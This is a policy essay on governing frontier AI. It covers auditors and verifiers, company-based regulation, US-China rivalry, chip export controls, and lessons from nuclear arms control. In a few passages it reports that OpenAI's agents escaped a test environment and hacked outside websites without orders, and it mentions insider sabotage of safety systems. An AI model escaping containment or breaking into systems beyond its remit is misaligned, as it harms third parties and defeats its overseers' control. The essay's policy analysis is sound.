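The legislature also dropped an expert commission that would have written safety standards. The July analysis *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records objections from the California Chamber of Commerce, which doubted that seven people could master so many industries. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, has promoted verification organisations in several states.

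In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the liability scholar Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that verification organisations repeat the rating agencies' mistake, because developers will look for the most lenient verifier and verifiers will compete for their business by being lenient. Supporters reply that the government can revoke a careless verifier's licence. Weil answers that this requires officials who can second-guess technical judgments, and that a government with such officials would have less need of private verifiers.

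SB 813 addresses part of the problem by letting verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Rating agencies had no such rule, and typically earned most of their fee only if the deal went ahead with their rating. But a verifier paid a fixed fee still hopes to be hired again. There are few frontier developers, and a verifier with five as clients would lose a fifth of its income from them if one left. For now, a lenient certificate would do less damage than an inflated AAA rating did, because nobody has to rely on it. The risk would grow if certificates became compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Illinois legislators have passed a requirement for annual outside audits.

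Anthropic has proposed that governments or a pooled fund should pay evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the developer it assesses. American regulators considered a similar idea for rating agencies but never adopted it. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let insurers check them, since an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers.

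AIG is an awkward precedent for Weil. It had its own money at stake in the mortgage market, yet the commission found that its senior managers did not understand the terms or risks of a $79 billion exposure. Weil accepts that insurers have little reason to price extreme catastrophes well, because they could not pay for them. AIG failed in this way, on a risk that looked remote and then caused losses everywhere at once. Insurers may still do better than paid auditors on smaller and more frequent accidents.

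Thomas would copy a different financial institution, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes binding rules for American brokerage firms. Every firm has to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and can overturn FINRA's decisions. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the government has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would give the same status to the Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers have already joined. Compulsory membership would stop a company from gaining an advantage by leaving, and the members could agree on safety without breaking antitrust law. However, FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while an AI equivalent would have perhaps a dozen, each rich enough to influence both the body and its supervisor. Thomas acknowledges this and wants independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers.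 Bowen's treatment at Citigroup supports the case for whistleblower protection.

### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that auditors and supervisors should be responsible for overseeing companies rather than particular models or uses. Rules for models usually apply above a threshold of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in a California bill vetoed in 2024. As computing becomes cheaper, that threshold covers more and more ordinary models. It also misses dangers that come from the software around a model or the computing power used to run it. Rules for uses burden the hospitals and shops that adopt AI, and can discourage them from adopting it.

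Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American companies train frontier models. A supervisor could then look at everything such a company does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. They compare this with the supervision of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. They do not want this approach to replace all other rules, and they leave open how strict the companies' duties should be.

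The 2026 break-ins support their case, because a supervisor of the whole company could have examined OpenAI's test environment before its agents escaped. That supervisor would not need the power to license each model, which Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid.

Company-based regulation also shares the weaknesses of bank regulation. Before 2008, much of the risk moved to lenders and investment funds that bank regulators did not cover. In AI, it could move to a small company that adapts an open-weight model and never reaches the spending threshold. Supervisors who mostly review a developer's own risk reports would repeat the approach that Spillenkothen regretted. They would need to run their own tests and have the power to stop a dangerous practice. Washington Mutual's history suggests they would also have to be willing to use that power while the company was still profitable.

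## Rival states with no common regulator

Courts, drug regulators and bank supervisors all need power over the companies they judge. An act of Congress would not bind a Chinese developer that builds and sells its models in China, and no authority stands above the American and Chinese governments. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. In the earlier example of two firms, fining only one handed the market to the other. A government that regulates alone may likewise fear handing the market to its rival.

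### A government's choice

Suppose careless AI companies in each of two rival countries cause damage of 30, which a strict rule in that country would prevent. If only one country adopts the rule, it falls behind and loses 20, while its rival gains 20. If both or neither adopt it, neither gains a lead. The outcome then depends on where the damage occurs.

| What the two governments do | All damage falls at home | Half the damage falls on the rival |
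|---|---|---|
| Both regulate | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one regulates | −20 for the one that regulates, −10 for the other | −35 for the one that regulates, +5 for the other |
| Neither regulates | −30 each | −30 each |

If all the damage falls at home, a government does better by regulating, whatever its rival does. If half the damage falls on the rival, the government does better by waiting. Both governments then wait and lose 30 each, even though each could sincerely say it would regulate if the other did.

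A government that adopts the rule gives up a lead worth 20 and avoids its own share of the damage. With these numbers, it will act alone only if more than two-thirds of the damage would fall at home. If the lead were worth more than 30, it would not act alone even if all the damage fell at home. Optimists and pessimists about international races therefore disagree mainly about how much of the harm stays in the country that allows it and how much governments value being ahead.

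### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the choice between innovation and regulation as a familiar one that governments have made differently. The European Union tends to regulate as a precaution, while the United States prefers to wait for known harm. They doubt that rivalry has slowed regulation in either the United States or China. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

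Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that a government has a reason to regulate AI even if its rival does not. Companies cut safety because other people are harmed by the accidents, but a country that lets its hospitals or carmakers adopt unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They think AI in ordinary products resembles nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Governments raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. Reactors endangered the people who lived near them, and the backlash badly hurt the industry in many countries.

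Their argument excludes military AI, and also cyberattacks on foreign countries, which they treat as misuse. They accept that governments in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home so that their own AI industry wins. In April 2025 they saw no sign of this, because American talk of a race with China was about building models rather than deploying them quickly. They still wanted safety advocates to keep pressing governments and thought international cooperation would have to play an important part.

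The argument works well for the harms it covers. If a Chinese hospital's AI system misreads scans, Chinese patients suffer and Americans do not.

### Harm that crosses borders

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the fallout. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after this. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

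The worst harm from Chernobyl, including thousands of cases of thyroid cancer, fell on Soviet citizens, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would predict. The Soviet government therefore had strong domestic reasons to be careful, yet it had built reactors of this type without the containment buildings that Western regulators usually required. Local harm restrains a government only if the people at risk can find out about the danger and object to it. The backlash against nuclear power was strongest in democracies.

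The claim that there was no race in nuclear power is also slightly too strong. In 1956 some members of Congress wanted the government to build power reactors quickly because they feared Britain and the Soviet Union would take the lead. But the House of Representatives voted their bill down, so the episode mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

AI agents are a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. An agent can break into a computer on another continent as easily as one nearby. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside foreign cyberattacks because they assume a deliberate attacker, but nobody at OpenAI ordered this one. Their categories have no clear place for an accidental cyberattack.

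Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, said in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if American AI agents entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, it would be unclear how one government could convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Chernobyl's fallout did not raise this problem because nobody could have mistaken it for an attack.

### What governments will risk for a lead

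The exclusion of military AI matters for civilian AI too, because the same general-purpose model can write software for a shop and look for weaknesses in a foreign network. A government that fears falling behind militarily has a reason to regulate its civilian developers lightly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

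American officials now put a very high value on leading in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

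These remarks weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 observation but don't overturn it, because they mostly concern model development and the observation was about adoption. The same administration also restricted Anthropic's models when it saw a security danger. And some of the domestic pressure Narayanan and Kapoor expected has appeared. More than half of voters in the November midterm elections told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats, many of whom had promised more oversight, won both houses of Congress.

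### China's rules and the pull of large markets

China regulates generative AI, though people who argue for keeping American rules light often assume it doesn't. Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for release. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones under China's rules, so a country can require an assessment before release and still compete.

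The Chinese rules fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since the government adopted them for fear of harm at home, including to its own authority. They are less reassuring about catastrophes, because much of the assessment concerns political content and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Those rules would not have covered a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

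A government can also reach foreign companies by controlling access to its customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because companies often find it cheaper to follow the European Union's rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whether the company is based in California or Hangzhou, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In the earlier example, this would be like the regulator fining both firms even though only one is based in its territory.

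Companies can avoid such rules by staying out of the market or selling a different version there. The Act also exempts military systems and most research and testing before a product goes on sale, so it leaves out some of the most dangerous activity. The American government opposes the spread of common rules. It has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

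### How closely the rivals follow

How much a country gives up by adopting a strict rule depends on the size of its lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Trump claimed in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but he cited no measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models lag by months. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so this is largely an estimate of the same gap.

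If the government reviewed every American model for 90 days before release, each would arrive three months later. The delays would not accumulate, because developers could work on the next model while they waited. A seven-month lead would shrink to about four months. At least nine months would remain if Trump's figures are right, but only one month would remain if the lead is the smallest gap that Epoch measured. The United States could therefore probably keep its lead through a review of this length, but a year-long pause would be much riskier.

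Epoch's estimate compares models whose abilities outsiders can measure, but developers keep some of their best models private and use them for their own research. A review before release would not slow that research, so it might shorten the lead by less than estimated. The leader would also stay cautious only while it was ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues found in their model.

A short lag also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that restrictions on models gain little time, although even a few months to prepare would be useful. Bessent said in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that keeping the technological lead was the best defence.

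### Export controls on chips

Since 2022 the United States has tried to widen its lead by restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the main way Washington can slow Chinese developers without Beijing's consent.

Chinese companies found a way around US export controls on advanced chips. An October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Restricted Nvidia chips were also recently found in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole,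 restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

Meanwhile the administration loosened controls on direct sales. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second-tier AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. They included 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and he thought they were probably many years behind.

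In mid-November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on renting out computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, as well as Macau. It requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

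The rental limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, 750 such chips would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. The department had already approved 880,000 chips for direct sale, more than a thousand times as many. If all of them were H200s, they could perform that many operations in under two days.

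The inconsistency arises partly because the administration is divided. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. It adds that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A data-centre operator could use that history to challenge the rule in court. Some members of Congress want to go further and permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

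American export controls have made advanced computing harder and more expensive for Chinese developers to get. Chinese models still follow American ones within months, though the gap might be smaller without the controls. The controls don't directly improve safety, since having fewer chips slows Chinese developers without making them more careful. They could help indirectly, because a longer lead would give the American government more room to impose strict rules at home. But the government would have to be willing to give up some of that lead for safety, and Trump has said he does not intend to slow down.

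### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Since September 2026, the US administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. American documents on these talks use the term for ordinary AI too, and the chip rule applies it to chips that have been on sale for years. The White House said China had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September summit still used "AI".

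The talks have produced several understandings, with very different standing:

| Subject | What exists in writing | What officials have added in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments announced in September that they would set one up | Bessent described it in November as a direct line for serious incidents |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments announced it in September, with the next exchange due in November | Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China while the United States was ahead |
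| Testing before release | No joint text | Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice |
| Human control of military decisions | No joint text | Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on it |

The September commitments are the firmest, but they appear in separate government statements, not in a treaty. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which sets up the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" but doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

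Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China later joined. It requires a government to report details, including the time, place and nature, of any accident that could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. The AI channel has no such terms yet. Bessent did not say in his prepared remarks of 10 November whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

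Exchanging testing practices could help both countries even while they compete, because neither gains if the other's model escapes. But Bessent described only what he expected, and in the same speech he said the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

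Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule that same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

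The military understanding is the most important result if it holds, and it has the weakest basis. Bessent described it in a television interview after returning from Shenzhen, but VOA reported that neither government included it in a written statement. His descriptions also differ. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in one version humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would let a machine choose the targets of a small drone strike.

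Liao supports the understanding but thinks it should clearly specify which decisions must remain with people. Otherwise, he expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Even a strike that an officer had ten seconds to approve would satisfy Bessent's wording, because the officer was involved in the decision.

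## Agreements between rivals and the example of nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, and no higher authority governed them. They still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons and to let each other's inspectors count them. Many researchers have asked whether rival governments could do the same for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

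### The nuclear record

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s, as Gard (2012) recalls in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in their regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026.

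Treaties were only partly responsible for the cuts in nuclear arsenals and the limited spread of the weapons. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. Comparing the spread with Kennedy's forecast also overstates the effect of treaties, because some governments never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

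The rest of the record is worse. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to work towards disarmament, while the other members agree not to have them and accept inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In May 2026 the members' third review conference in a row ended without an agreed document, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The total number of warheads in the world is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available to armed forces rose by about 130 during 2025.

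### The plan that failed

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. A United Nations authority would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only after other countries had admitted inspectors and forgone weapons and the system was working. The Soviet Union demanded that the United States disarm first. Negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body, followed in 1957.

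Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for its lessons about new technologies. By Hatz's account, they see the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, and they blame the failure on Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They conclude in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes can win broad support but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". This is a useful warning about the developers and officials who now endorse a slower pace for AI, since they give up little by doing so until somebody proposes terms.

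Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A rival will judge any AI treaty the same way. If the United States proposed a freeze on training while its models were seven months ahead, China would see the proposal as an attempt to keep it behind.

After the plan failed, the American stockpile grew to about 31,000 warheads by 1967 and the Soviet one to about 40,000 by 1986. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet test. It froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands more.

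### Why later agreements worked

By then, deterrence had made limits easier to accept. Both countries had submarines that could survive an attack and strike back, so either would lose its own cities if it started a nuclear war. Each had far more warheads than it needed to retaliate. Secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either side little, and the other would have had time to respond. An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors caught only large violations.

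Nuclear weapons also depend on materials that inspectors can measure. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a country to make one weapon. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a country has to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to extract 25 kilograms at weapons grade. That would take roughly 6,000 of Iran's early centrifuges a year, and plants of that size are hard to hide. Ordinary reactor fuel is usually less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell civilian from military use by testing a sample.

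Even so, the IAEA missed a large secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, because its inspectors checked the sites and materials that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement, which lets inspectors visit other places and test dust for traces of uranium. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

### How New START counted warheads

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, deployed and ready for use, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains. Each side checked the other in several steps:

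1. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged figures for their forces. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
2. They notified each other when a weapon moved, entered service or left it. They sent more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years.
3. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, with little more than a day's notice. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose with a cover over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
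4. Satellites watched for anything the other side had not declared, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Because the hosts had to declare every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick, a few checks tested the whole declaration. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner admitted. Ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and thirty checks a 96 per cent chance. A government might hide a few extra warheads, but it would struggle to hide enough to matter.

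The treaty also gave up accuracy for a figure that both sides could check. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, because inspectors could not count bombs that were not loaded. In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues, who include the bombs stored at bomber bases, estimate about 1,670 long-range warheads for 2026.

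The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, complaining that the West was openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, but it promised to respect the limits. Trump later called the treaty "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, a radio station's copy of an ABC News report, reports that Washington had accused Russia of blocking inspections but never of exceeding the limits. The counting method had worked, and it stopped because of an unrelated war.

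### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump's administration argues that a treaty with Russia alone makes no sense while China builds up its forces. China replies that it has no reason to negotiate as an equal, since it has about 620 warheads and the United States has more than 5,000.

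Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons for the first time as a group in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits. A week earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The Arms Control Association's account of the statement does not mention such a commitment.

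### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are the best candidate for a material that inspectors could count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the supply of these chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment.

| | Material for a bomb | Chips for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | about 29,000 Nvidia H100s for 100 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of top speed |
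| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled item | 1 to 3 companies at many steps of production |
| How inspectors could find it | radiation, dust samples, large plants | serial numbers, sales records, electricity use |
| Civilian use | reactor fuel, which a test can distinguish from weapons material | almost any business, on the same chips |
| Copying the result | impossible without more material | almost free |

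Larger training runs are easier to see. Belfield thought a run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. No government could hide a run that size. But a cluster of 29,000 H100s needs only about 40 megawatts, and its building would look like any other data centre from above.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. A thief who steals plutonium gets one bomb's worth and deprives the owner of it, but a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can make a thousand copies and run them on far fewer chips than the developer needed for training. Secrecy offers little protection. In another study that Hatz reviews, Ord found that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb project, and he expects AI secrets to leak as quickly under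 similar security.

Private companies' lead in AI is a smaller obstacle to inspections than it might seem. IAEA inspectors visit reactors owned by private utilities, in Japan for example, and a government that signs a treaty can order its companies to admit inspectors. Companies will worry about their trade secrets, but armies had a similar worry about warhead designs and accepted inspections with the warheads covered. Belfield describes a possible equivalent for AI, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean the chip is running undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

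Deterrence works only on people who decide whether to attack, so it cannot restrain AI agents that act without orders, as OpenAI's did in July. Nuclear powers faced a similar problem and fitted warheads with coded locks to stop rogue officers from using them. According to Hatz, Ding studied when the United States succeeded in sharing nuclear safety methods with its rivals, and found that simple ideas were easier to pass on. Complex systems required engineers from both sides to work together, which exposed secrets and needed trust. Nobody yet has an equivalent lock for AI agents, so rivals have no similarly simple method to share.

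### An inspection agency for AI

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2023 that advanced AI might need something like the IAEA. Belfield developed this idea into a proposal for an International AI Agency, which would both check safeguards and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the network of government testing institutes and move gradually from joint tests to inspections of data centres.

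Hatz finds that most researchers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. They mention the speed of AI development, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one Hiroshima created about nuclear weapons. The strongest objection is that the IAEA can report a violation, but punishing it is up to the UN Security Council, where the leading AI powers could veto any penalty.

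The IAEA mostly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it does not police the arsenals of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have them. An AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI, because they have the most dangerous models. New START is a closer precedent, since the two strongest nuclear powers inspected each other and each could respond to a violation by withdrawing.

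### Verification through chips

Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that pass the agency's checks could import the most advanced chips. It would begin with a registry that gives every chip an identity. Random audits would follow, and later chips might have monitoring features built in.

Audits of registered chips could work with small samples. If a country has a million registered chips and diverts 30,000 to a secret training run, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But these audits cover only registered chips, so they would miss smuggled chips and those that China is trying to make for itself, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret plants.

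The main objection is that chips are only an indirect measure of danger. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing a frontier model needs, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer that kept to a limit of 10²⁶ operations could in three years train a model that would need 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations today. The 1972 missile agreement failed in this way, because it limited launchers while each launcher became more destructive. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but then it would cover more and more ordinary businesses.

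Baker, who studied nuclear verification for its lessons about AI, is more hopeful. Hatz reports his view that the difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Doing so in advance is demanding, since Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build.

Other proposals offer countries a reward for joining. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and deny chips to non-members. Its model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. That programme also contributed to India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Sharing AI services would be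 safer than sharing chips or model weights, because the provider could cut off access.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes that countries rely at first on deterrence rather than a treaty. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres if those failed. Each government would expect this and so would not try for dominance. The scheme would need few inspectors, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like it already exists, because data centres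 are vulnerable and large countries spy on each other.

The main objection to deterrence by threat of sabotage is that a government would have to recognise when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress in AI is gradual, and a decisive advance might just be better software in a data centre that looks the same as before. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if its rival achieved dominance and 30 in the conflict that sabotage would start. If sabotage is certain to work, the government gains by attacking once it thinks the rival has more than a 30 per cent chance of success. If sabotage would only halve that chance, because the rival has backups and several sites, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Honest analysts could disagree about any project's chance of success by more than the 30 points between these thresholds. The threat would then fail to deter a rival that expected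 to be underestimated, or it would lead to war over a project that would have failed anyway.

Under mutual assured destruction, a government that does nothing is safe from retaliation, so waiting is usually the better choice. Under MAIM, a government gains by attacking early, before its rival finishes the project, and the countries involved also have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree in advance on which projects would provoke an attack. That would help, but governments would still have to do much of the defining and monitoring that makes a treaty hard.

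### Luck, management and cost

The nuclear peace nearly failed several times. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a colleague, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

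Eighty-one years without nuclear war are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If the chance of war were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years, yet war within the next century would be more likely than not. By the statistical standard used in drug trials, the record rules out only annual chances above about 3.6 per cent. The real risk has varied from year to year, so these figures illustrate the limits of the evidence rather than estimate the risk.

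Luck is therefore part of the explanation, but governments used the time it gave them to reach agreements. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communication line in 1963, within a year of the Cuban crisis, and agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. An AI race may not allow such a slow start. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, while Chinese developers have recently taken about seven months to match the best American models.

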